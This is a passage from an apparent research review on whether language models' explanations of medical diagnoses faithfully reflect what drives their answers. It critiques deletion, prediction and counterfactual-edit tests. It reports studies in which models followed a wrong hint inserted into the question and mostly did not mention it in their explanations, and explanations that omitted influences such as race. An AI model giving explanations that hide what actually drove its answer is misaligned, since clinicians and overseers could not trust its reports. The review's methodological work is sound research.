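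Redundant findings would produce the same result. If five findings all point to one disease, the question is easy, the model gets it right every time, and no single deletion changes the answer. Consistent with this, the model MiniMax-M2.5 scored an average of 0.035 on questions that most of the models got right and 0.382 on the hardest ones.

Confident answers are also harder to overturn even when no finding duplicates another. Suppose deleting a finding divides the odds of the leading answer by 4, and only one other answer is in contention. An answer at 97% falls to 89% and stays in first place, while an answer at 70% falls to 37% and drops to second. The deletion divides the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the finding counts as causal only in the second, because the leading answer changes.

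The model's answer can also change by chance. If a model gives one answer in 60% of runs and another in 40%, two runs of the same question will disagree 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of the time. A tester who deleted an irrelevant word between the two runs would wrongly conclude that the word affected the diagnosis nearly half the time. With a split of 95% to 5%, this would happen less than 10% of the time.

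The published consistency figures can be used to estimate how much randomness contributed. Two runs can't match more often than the most common answer appears, so at a consistency of 0.91 they must differ at least 9% of the time. If the runs give only two different answers to each question, they differ on average at most 2 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 16%, of the time. The table gives this range for each model, assuming that the deletion runs were as random as the repeated ones.

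| Model | Consistency | Answer changes on a plain rerun (estimate) | Answer changes after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.96 | 4–8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 8–15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.92 | 8–15% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 9–16% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 17–28% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.73 | 27–39% | 28% |

For the last three models, variation between reruns of the unedited question could account for the entire score. Deletions changed the first three models' answers more often than reruns would, so at least some of the edits had an effect. Bolla and colleagues already had ten runs of every unedited question and could have subtracted this baseline without new runs.

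Randomness would also explain why wrong answers score higher. Bentegeac and colleagues found that models tend to assign lower token probabilities to their wrong answers, and a less probable answer changes more often whatever the tester deletes.

Inconsistency between runs doesn't fully explain why 90% of deletions changed the answer on the questions where MedGemma was least consistent, since two runs that choose between two options should disagree at most half the time. There can't be many such questions, perhaps 20 out of 150, given how consistent MedGemma was overall. When two answers are nearly tied, deleting any finding might change which one the model chooses. The original answer may also have been one the model rarely gives. Nearly every later run would then differ from it, and all the factors would look causal.

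None of this rules out shortcuts. A model that had memorised the exam question would be correct and consistent, and deleting findings one at a time wouldn't change its answer. Deleting all the cited findings at once would help to distinguish memorisation from redundancy. The answer should change if the findings were merely redundant, but stay the same if the model had memorised the question.

### How to delete a diagnosis that isn't there

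Bolla and colleagues illustrate their score with a newborn girl who has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and had an alcohol problem. The question asks what doctors would most likely find on evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five factors:

| Cited factor | Where it appears in the printed example | Result of the deletion |
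|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Jaw and palate | Same answer |
| Cardiac anomalies | Vessel leaving the heart | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Mother's history | Same answer |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Nowhere in the case | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Only as an answer option, "Low PTH" | Changed |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome doesn't appear to be in the case. The model inferred it from the findings on the way to its answer. If there was nothing to delete, the second prompt was the same as the first, and the answer changed only because the model was run again. If the deletion removed some other text, the result shows the effect of removing that text, not DiGeorge syndrome.

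In the printed example, hypoparathyroidism corresponds only to the option that the model chose. Deleting that option would force the model to change its answer, and keeping it would again mean deleting nothing. Of the three factors that describe the patient or her mother, only one changed the answer when deleted, which gives a score of 0.33.

GPT-4o-mini also seems unstable on this question, because it changed its answer after one of three rewordings that kept the clinical content. The changes after the impossible deletions may therefore be random. One example can't show how common the problem is, but a prompt that asks for "clinical concepts" can lead the model to list diagnoses as well as findings.

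### What each method can establish

| | Matton and colleagues | Bolla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and models | 30 questions, 3 models | 150 questions, 6 models |
| What they delete | Every finding in the question | The factors that the model cites |
| Runs of each edited version | 50 | Apparently one |
| What counts as an effect | Any change in the mix of answers | A different answer letter |
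| Score | Correlation between effects and mentions | Share of cited factors that change the answer |
| Allowance for randomness | Repeated runs and a statistical model | None in the score |
| Can find an important omission | Yes | No |

Bolla and colleagues use a score that is much easier to understand, and they didn't need a second model to write the edited cases. Their larger sample of questions makes the averages more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias if redundant findings always lower the score and unstable answers always raise it.

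The 23.3% supports only the claim that removing a single factor these models cited usually left the answer unchanged. The other 76.7% of factors may still have influenced the answer, though Bolla and colleagues call two of them "post-hoc rationalisations" in their worked example. They acknowledge elsewhere that deletion can leave redundant clues in place and that the score can be too high or too low.

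Matton and colleagues can say more about a single question, especially when a finding has a large effect and no explanation mentions it. Their averages are weaker evidence because redundancy affects them too, and with 30 questions the intervals cover almost the whole range from useless explanations to fairly faithful ones.

### Newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication on newer models. It tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to quote an exact phrase from the question for each reasoning step. The researchers then replaced one phrase at a time with a redaction marker. Only about 10% of these edits changed the answer, an even lower figure than in the earlier work.

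The exact quotations avoid the DiGeorge problem, because every deleted phrase was in the case. Redundancy is still a problem, as Jiang and colleagues note in their review. They also found that faithfulness is the least well covered part of clinical reasoning tests.

Wrong answers again changed more readily than right ones. Removing steps slightly lowered accuracy for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues conclude that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. They compared percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. The published figures imply that a redaction made a right answer wrong about 5% of the time and corrected a wrong one about 33% of the time, which is nearly 5 of the 92 questions and fewer than 3 of the 8.

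In their other main experiment, they added a hint such as "The correct answer is option B" to each question and checked whether the explanation mentioned that the model had used it. When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned using the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

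This result is better evidence of incomplete explanations than any of the deletion averages. The effect is far too large to be random, and redundancy can't explain it. The result is less informative about diagnosis, because a hint from the user is not a clinical finding, and a model might treat the hint as an instruction.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment that edits the model's written reasoning rather than the case. On 486 medical questions, removing any one reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. This is not very surprising, since the model still had the whole case and could work out the missing step again.

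Luo and colleagues, including Matton, reran the correlation test on 2026 models with non-medical questions. They replaced the divergence with a simpler distance, which is the size of the probability shift when there are two answers. They also dropped the hierarchical model because open models are cheap enough to run more often. On 100 questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, the scores were 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.73 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.62 for Gemma-4-12B. These scores can't be compared with the medical ones, so they don't show that explanations of diagnoses have improved.

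For Qwen3.5-27B, Luo and colleagues counted 25 instances in which the explanation gave a piece of information much more weight than its effect justified, and 12 in which it gave much less. Some of the 25 may only reflect redundancy.

Their main proposal is a repair in which a second model deletes everything that the first model's explanation didn't credit, and the first model then answers again using only what is left. This cut the number of hidden influences in Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6, but it didn't reduce them in the smaller Qwen model, whose explanations credited different information from one run to the next.

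The repair makes sense if the hidden influence is something like a job applicant's gender, which shouldn't affect the answer. In a medical case, it could remove evidence that the model was right to use. For the woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, it would delete the statement that she was alert and oriented. That would make Claude's explanation more complete, but Claude might then recommend in-patient psychiatric therapy, which might be worse advice.

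## Whether models can predict the effect of an edit

Suppose a model's explanation attributes its diagnosis of heart disease mainly to the patient's age. If the explanation is accurate, a reader should be able to predict the model's answer for a similar but much younger patient. Some researchers test this by giving the explanation to a second model, which predicts the first model's answer to a changed case. Others have the first model edit the case in a way that should change its own answer, then check whether the answer changes.

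### Predicting the answer for a similar patient

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the first approach:

1. A model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's record, the answer and a slightly different record. It predicts what the first model will answer for the different record.
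3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
4. The first model answers the question for the different record, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

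If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the improvement is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the normalized gain is 0.30. The same improvement from a starting accuracy of 0.50 would be a normalized gain of 0.12. A negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

### Why they used real records

Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of records from each of seven datasets. Three are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The other four cover income, bank customers, staff turnover and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The staff records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas, so 5,000 of the 7,000 pairs contain real records.

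A template turns each record into a short description. One describes a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, a flat ST segment, and normal cholesterol and blood pressure. Both descriptions in a pair use the same template, so the rest of the text stays the same.

The two records differ in at most two details. Most earlier tests, including the one by Matton and colleagues, changed one finding at a time, so they couldn't check whether an explanation correctly describes how findings work together, like the fever and the recent trip in the malaria example. Using existing records also avoids the impossible patients that editing a single finding can create.

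Records that differ too much would also be a problem, because the model's explanation of its answer on one might not help anyone predict its answer on the other. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on how heavy it believes a dollar bill is. When Mayne and colleagues let the records differ in more details, the gain shrank.

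If an edit changes two details, a wrong prediction doesn't show which one the explanation misrepresented. The method tests the explanation as a whole and can't measure the importance of a single finding.

### How much the explanations helped

The test covered 18 models, all from 2025, and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows five of the models.

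| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Some models' explanations made the predictions worse on the dilemmas.

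No predictor could have reached 100%, because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer would have scored 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B and 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The models were right about heart disease in only 48% to 61% of cases. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the gain, since the predictor has to match the model's answer whether or not it is correct. But a record with 8 to 13 details, most of them in broad categories, is much simpler than a written case, and the explanations might be less helpful for a real diagnosis.

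### Most of the gain doesn't need self-knowledge

An explanation could help the predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it, either because it contains sensible medical reasoning or because it makes the predictor more likely to keep the original answer. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing the explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

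The swapped explanations still gave gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. The difference was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but explanations from a model without that knowledge still gave about nine tenths of the gain.

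In one example from the staff records, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed her low salary and junior post given her age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors got both answers right when given each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

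The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12. The stronger ones had less room to improve, but their normalized gains were also smaller, at about 24% compared with 33% to 36%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the same pattern with general-knowledge questions, where explanations raised accuracy by about 0.31 for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one. The explanations also helped human participants.

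A gain may be small because the predictor ignored the explanation, rather than because the explanation was uninformative. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors seem mostly to solve the task themselves and use their own answer as the prediction. On several text-sorting tasks, a predictor that saw only the task and the category names matched the other model's answers more than 70% of the time. Always giving the correct answer would have matched them only 50% of the time, so the two models must have made many of the same mistakes.

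### Helpful on average, misleading in some cases

The gain is a net figure, so it can be positive even when explanations make some correct predictions wrong. Suppose a predictor gets 720 of 1,000 cases right without explanations. With them, it gets 150 of the other cases right but 50 of the original 720 wrong. Its total rises to 820, a normalized gain of 100 ÷ 280, or 36%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may just have been hard to predict, or the model may have answered one of the two questions at random.

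Other explanations are clearly misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her managerial job as the main reason. It reversed its answer for a black, divorced woman whose other details were the same. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both changed, we can't tell from this pair which one mattered.

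In the breast cancer data, pairs that differed in whether the patient had received radiotherapy were 1.83 times as likely as other pairs to mislead every predictor. The tumour's degree of malignancy had the largest influence on the answers, but changing it didn't make misleading explanations more common. A doctor therefore can't assume that explanations go wrong mainly on the findings that most influence the answer.

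Explanations of medical advice may be less reliable than explanations of a yes-or-no answer. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer patients' questions and explain its advice. They then wrote similar questions to which the explanation should also apply. The new answers included 51% to 59% of the suggestions in the explanations, compared with 81% to 89% of the expected content in a news summary task. The medical figure is rough because GPT-4 Turbo also split each explanation into separate points, and it did this correctly for only 57% of the medical explanations.

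### When the model writes the edit

A doctor could also ask the model what would have to change in the case for it to give a different answer. The reply is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, for example "If the patient's blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted no heart disease." The tester can check it by giving the model the edited case in a new session.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models in this way. Their heart disease task describes patients only by age (11 values), sex (2), blood pressure (8) and cholesterol (11), which gives 1,936 possible patients. Each model first diagnosed all of them, so the researchers knew which changes to a patient would alter its diagnosis and which of those changes was the smallest.

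They measured the size of a change by dividing the change in each finding by that finding's full range and averaging over the four findings. Blood pressure runs from 110 to 180, so lowering it from 150 to 130 has a size of (20 ÷ 70) ÷ 4, or about 0.07. If that were the smallest change that worked and the model proposed one of size 0.40, it would have overshot by 0.33.

When researchers asked only for a change that would alter the answer, 91% to 100% of the proposed changes worked. But the average overshoot was between 0.19 and 0.50, and in about a third of cases OpenAI's o3 went to the maximum or minimum point of the dataset. Such an edit changes the answer, but the doctor learns little from it about the point at which the model's answer switches.

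Asking for the smallest change that would work nearly eliminated the overshoot, but only 19% to 34% of the changes altered the answer, and the rest were too small. A doctor who relied on one of those would wrongly believe, for example, that a slightly lower blood pressure would have led to a different diagnosis. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) had also found that models' answers often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

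Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, since o3 could compare distances perfectly. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning on a similar task about house prices. The model never tried to predict its own answer and often reasoned as if some other system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own behavior raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

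Models may be bad at predicting the effect of an edit because nothing in their training rewards it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, provide some support for this idea. They edited prompts from real conversations, measured how the model's behaviour changed, and trained models to predict the results for themselves. The trained models also improved on kinds of prompt not in the training data. This is only a promising sign for diagnosis, because the prompts were mostly ordinary user requests.

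Asking a model for its reasons before it writes an edit may not help. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this on film reviews and pairs of sentences in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Models that first listed the key evidence wrote smaller edits and more often changed the words that people considered important, but these edits were less likely to change the model's answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

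### Edits that should make another answer correct

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had the six models from their deletion test edit 150 full MedQA exam questions. For each question, the target was the first answer option that the model had not chosen. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the edited question. An attempt was valid if the model chose the target and the change was plausible and small.

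Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma-27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, and the other five models in between 10.0% and 25.3%. Accuracy on the original questions did not reliably predict success. DeepSeek-R1 answered 81.6% of them correctly but wrote a valid edit in only 10.0% of its attempts.

| Type of failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stayed the same | 385 | 57.3% |
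| The edit changed too much | 175 | 26.0% |
| The edit stated the target answer instead of changing the clinical facts | 104 | 15.5% |
| The program could not read the output | 8 | 1.2% |

In one valid attempt, the question was about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a 50 kg man with a suspected pulmonary embolism. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. The target answer was 3,000 units, so MedGemma doubled his weight to 100 kg. The edit is correct, but few diagnoses have a formula like this one that shows exactly what to change.

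In one failed attempt, the case described a young man with symptoms of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. GPT-4o mini had to edit the case so that its answer would change to a biopsy result more typical of ulcerative colitis, a related disease. It changed the man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. A better edit would probably have had to change several findings, including which parts of the bowel were inflamed, and the judge might then have rejected it for changing too much.

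A weakness of the test is that the target answer depends on the order of the options, so some questions may have no small edit that makes it correct. MedGemma's result suggests that at least 63% of the questions do have one, provided that the judge was right to accept MedGemma's edits. Clinicians didn't attempt the task, so there is no human score for comparison.

But the judge was also a language model. GPT-4o mini assessed the plausibility of 837 edits and MedGemma assessed the other 63, and both were among the models being tested. No clinician reviewed the edits. This matters most for the 385 attempts in which the answer stayed the same. The edit may have been medically wrong, as in the Crohn's case, which would be a gap in the model's medical knowledge. Or the edit may have been right and the model didn't respond to it, which would mean the model failed to predict its own behavior.

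### Why low deletion scores are compatible with these gains

In the deletion test by Bolla and colleagues, removing a cited finding usually left the answer unchanged. This counted against the explanation, but in a prediction test it can count in the explanation's favour. Suppose a model diagnoses embolism from the two scan sentences in the earlier example and explains that either would be enough. Deleting one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, as a reader of the explanation would predict, yet the deletion score is zero.

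Explanations helped the predictors in the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues in a similar way. When the first model gave the same answer to both records, the predictors wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, but in only 12% to 20% with it. Some of the gain therefore came from recognizing that a difference between two patients didn't affect the model's answer.

The prediction test is also easier to pass, because an explanation can improve predictions by correctly describing a few influences while leaving out others. Claude's explanations, for example, left out the mental state of the woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Such an explanation misleads the reader only about patients who differ in what it left out.

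Writing a minimal edit is harder than either of the other tasks. A reader who is correctly told that high blood pressure counted towards heart disease can predict that a patient with even higher pressure will get the same diagnosis. To write the smallest edit that reverses the diagnosis, the model would have to identify the pressure at which its answer changes, whether that is 140, 130 or 120.

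## Edits that should change nothing, and side effects of editing

An edit test is meant to change only one finding in a case, but the edit often changes something else too, or leaves in text that contradicts the edit. Some of these side effects exaggerate the shift in the model's diagnosis, and others hide it.

Suppose a case describes a man with a cough and a temperature of 39°C, and a later line reads "given paracetamol for fever". Deleting the temperature doesn't remove the fever, because the later line still mentions it. Changing the temperature to 37°C makes the case contradict itself, or perhaps describe a man whose paracetamol has worked. Neither edit measures how having no fever would affect the model's diagnosis.

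Matton and colleagues found similar errors in their own edits, which GPT-4o wrote. It deleted the word "man" to hide a 34-year-old patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in the text. In another case, it deleted an ultrasound result that showed a mass near a woman's ovary but kept the question about which cells "this adnexal mass" came from. The question therefore referred to a mass that the edited case didn't report.

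Their 10% error rate comes from a sample of only 50 edits, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Even at 10%, about one edit per question would be faulty. For each question they discuss individually, they checked the edits, so the errors mainly affect their averages.

### What a missing finding means

When a tester deletes a finding, the model is supposed to treat it as unknown. But doctors often leave normal results out of their notes, so a model could reasonably treat a missing temperature as normal. It could also treat the temperature as never measured.

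The difference can be large. In the earlier example, 60% of patients with the disease have the finding, compared with 15% of patients without it, so the finding raises the probability of the disease from 20% to 50%. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 85, or about 0.47. After the deletion, a model that treats the finding as unknown should return to 20%, a shift of 30 points. A model that treats it as absent should fall to about 11%, a shift of 39 points. Both models weight the finding correctly and differ only in how they treat a finding that the text doesn't mention.

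Edits from the same paper can also differ in this way. For one of Matton and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o deleted the results of a man's overnight sleep study. In the edited case, a doctor had advised the study, but the man might not have had it yet. For another question, GPT-4o replaced an ultrasound result with a statement that the findings were unknown.

A tester can find out how a model treats a missing finding by comparing the case with the finding deleted to two other versions, one that reads "temperature not recorded" and one that reads "no fever". If the model gives about the same probability when the finding is deleted as when it is "not recorded", it is treating the finding as unknown. The wording of a negative finding also matters, as the two prompts in the Geneva score study showed.

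*MedClarify* (2026), which presents a diagnostic system that asks follow-up questions, measured the effect of hiding a whole category of findings. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory tests, 16.6 without the imaging, and 7.2 without the symptoms. The lost information could explain these drops, as could the model treating missing results as normal, or both. One advantage of letting the model ask questions is that when it asks for a missing result, it evidently isn't treating that result as normal.

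### When a second model writes the edit

An editing model can also change parts of the case that it should have left alone, or leave in details that it should have removed. When told to remove the vital signs of a confused, jaundiced man with a blood pressure of 80/50, GPT-4o removed his temperature, blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate, but also his body mass index. It kept a later sentence about his blood pressure improving to 101/70 after treatment, which implies that it had been low.

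A simple program that marks every changed word would catch the missing body mass index, but noticing that the later sentence reveals the low blood pressure requires some understanding of the case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models that check clinical notes tend to miss omissions, so a model used to check the edits might confirm that the fever had gone without noticing that a rash had gone too. The models in the study did better when they listed all the facts in the source and checked each one, but they still missed an omission if the note restated the fact elsewhere.

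### Findings that belong together

Some findings can't be edited realistically without changing others. Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' editing method to their own datasets and got several inconsistent cases. One original record described a breast cancer patient in her sixties whose menopause came at age 40 or later. The edit changed her age to between 30 and 39 but left the menopause as it was, creating an impossible case. The model's answer then depends partly on how it handles the contradiction, so a change in the answer can't be attributed to age alone.

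Another edit changed an employee's job from entry-level to executive but kept the salary below $3,000 a month. No such employee appears in the data, but one could exist. An unusual case like this is less of a problem, because the model can accept the details as given, and its answer still shows how it uses the job title.

Matton and colleagues avoided most contradictions in their medical test by only removing findings, but their lists sometimes contained overlapping findings. For a man with a heart attack, GPT-4o listed "the patient's symptoms" and "the patient's reason for the medical visit" separately, although both referred to the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. Removing either one removed the same text, so a tester who added up the effects would count that text twice.

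### Text unlike the training data

A deletion can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as half a sentence or a row of blanks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which predates today's chatbots, pointed out that when accuracy falls after a deletion, the cause may be either the lost information or the strangeness of what remains. It proposed deleting the same inputs from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether accuracy still fell.

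Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) developed the objection further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that the deletion caused the shift, since nothing else changed, but they are concerned about how people interpret it. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned about a finding. If the model was never trained on text like the edited version, though, its output also depends on chance factors in training, such as the random numbers the model started from.

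One study tested small language models by randomly removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in their input. How far accuracy fell depended on the method of removal, even when the removed words were the same. With BERT on one dataset, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with a mask marker that was part of BERT's training.

They also trained models on texts with most of the words missing, so that gaps would be familiar. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the most damaging deletions they found by random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by an average of 56 points, but the specially trained model's by only 32. Unfamiliarity with gaps probably inflated the ordinary model's drop, though the two models may also have learned to rely on different words.

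These numbers don't apply to current models, which were trained on many incomplete notes and can probably handle one missing sentence. The objection is more serious when an edit breaks the grammar or leaves a visible redaction mark. Most testers can't retrain a commercial model, so they have to write edited notes that could pass for real ones.

### Exam questions answered from memory

A model that has memorised a public exam question may give the same answer whatever the tester deletes. This makes findings look less important than they would be in a new case.

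*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested how much text models could reproduce from MedQA. After reading 50 tokens, PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, regenerated 30-token passages 18.2% of the time, and up to 40% of the time with longer inputs. The rate for Llama 3, a general model, was 3.1%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 14 newer models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so their scores probably don't come mainly from memory.

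Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that the method can err in both directions. A model may use distinctive options to guess a question it hasn't seen, and a model that can't reconstruct a question may still have seen it. An edit test also leaves most of the question's text intact, which makes recognising the question easier than reconstructing it.

They also found that withholding the answer options lowered mean accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Editing the case leaves these options in place, so a model may still answer correctly after a finding is deleted partly because the right diagnosis is on the list.

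A model's explanations rarely show that it has recognised a dataset. Among more than 145,000 explanations, Mayne and colleagues found four in which Gemini 3 Pro identified a question as coming from a well-known diabetes dataset. The model may have recognised other questions without this appearing in its explanations. New, unpublished cases are the best protection against memorisation.

### Why almost any change lowers the leading diagnosis

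Suppose a model gives 60% to either embolism or pneumonia and 40% to the other, depending on the exact wording of the case, and each is equally likely to lead. The tester runs the original case and picks the leading diagnosis, which has 60%. After a harmless rewording, that diagnosis has 60% half the time and 40% half the time, for an average of 50%. Its probability therefore falls by 10 points on average, although no finding has changed.

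This is regression to the mean. The tester chose the diagnosis because its number was high, and it was high partly by luck, so the next number will tend to be lower. Choosing the diagnosis before running the original case avoids the problem.

High probabilities also have more room to fall than to rise. If a harmless edit is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 4, a diagnosis at 95% either rises to 98.7% or falls to 82.6%. The average is 90.7%, more than 4 points lower, even though the average change in log-odds is zero. A diagnosis below 50% would tend to rise for the same reason.

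Counting changed answers is even more one-sided, because any source of instability can only add to the count.

### How often harmless edits change answers

*Compared to What?* calls every edit a "compound treatment" because it changes both a piece of information and the words that express it. On the paper's exam vignettes, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a rewording of one sentence. The difference could easily be due to chance.

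The paper also reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which changed the patient's gender or the writing style of clinical texts, for example by making the patient sound less sure. The original analysis concluded that such changes affected models more than human experts. When the reanalysis compared the changes with rewordings of similar size, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. If the threshold was the usual 5%, about six would be significant by chance alone.

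Bolla and colleagues had the data for a similar comparison but didn't make it. They deleted the concepts each model cited, and they also had GPT-4o-mini reword every question three times. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the answer.

| Model | After a paraphrase | After deleting a cited concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% | +19 points |
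| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% | +13 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% | +9 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% | −1 point |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% | −23 points |

On average across the six models, paraphrasing the question changed 22.5% of the answers and deleting a cited concept changed 25%, but the models differed clearly. Deleting a cited concept changed DeepSeek's answer more than twice as often as rewording the whole question did, so at least some of those concepts influenced its answers. The results for MiniMax and GLM show no sign that the cited concepts mattered more than the wording.

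The comparison is rough because the edits differed in size. A paraphrase rewrote the whole question, while a deletion removed only the mentions of one concept. That difference probably explains the result for OpenBioLLM, which was sensitive to any rewriting.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the clinical content. The question about the newborn girl mentions a small jaw and a cleft palate. The published extract of the rewording that changed GPT-4o-mini's answer mentions only "distinct facial features". If the full version was equally vague, the paraphrase removed evidence and wasn't a fair control.

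Clinicians can help check whether an edit is harmless. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares clinicians with five models on triage decisions after realistic edits, such as removing the patient's gender. If clinicians also change their decisions after a supposedly harmless edit, the edit may have changed something that matters.

### A 45-year-old man who is also a 25-year-old woman

To test the effect of demographic details, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues began each of their 150 exam questions with a short description of the patient as male or female and as white, Black or Hispanic. They tested six models with all six descriptions, and the model's answer differed from its answer to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

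The openings also included an age. The program was meant to keep the age given in the question and otherwise use 45, but it sometimes used 45 even when the question gave a different age. Some openings described a 45-year-old when the case was about a newborn. In a case about double vision, an opening about a 45-year-old white man runs into the original description of a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. MedGemma changed its answer to that case after four of the six openings. Some of these changes could be responses to race or sex, but others could come from the wrong age, the contradiction or the broken grammar.

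The test had no neutral opening for comparison, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their answers vary. Based on earlier estimates for the same six models, rerunning the original questions would change about 12% to 20% of the answers. The 20.3% is therefore weak evidence of demographic bias. The rates published for the individual models average 36%, which doesn't fit the total, so the two sets of figures must count different things.

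Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a clean causal test. A better test would compare the openings with one another. "A 45-year-old white man" and "a 45-year-old Black man" add the same amount of text and the same wrong age, so a consistent difference in results between them would be much harder to attribute to either.

### A corrected estimate

The basic correction is simple:

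corrected shift = mean shift from the real edit − mean shift from matched control edits

Suppose the original case of the woman with the swollen calf gives embolism an average probability of 70%. The tester writes five versions in which the calf is normal, each worded differently. The tester also writes five control versions that make changes of similar size to details with no bearing on embolism, such as which knee the surgeon replaced years earlier in a patient with two old operations. To keep the patient the same, the tester adds these details to every version, including the original. The model answers each version 20 times, with these invented results:

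| | Average probability for each wording | Mean | Shift from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
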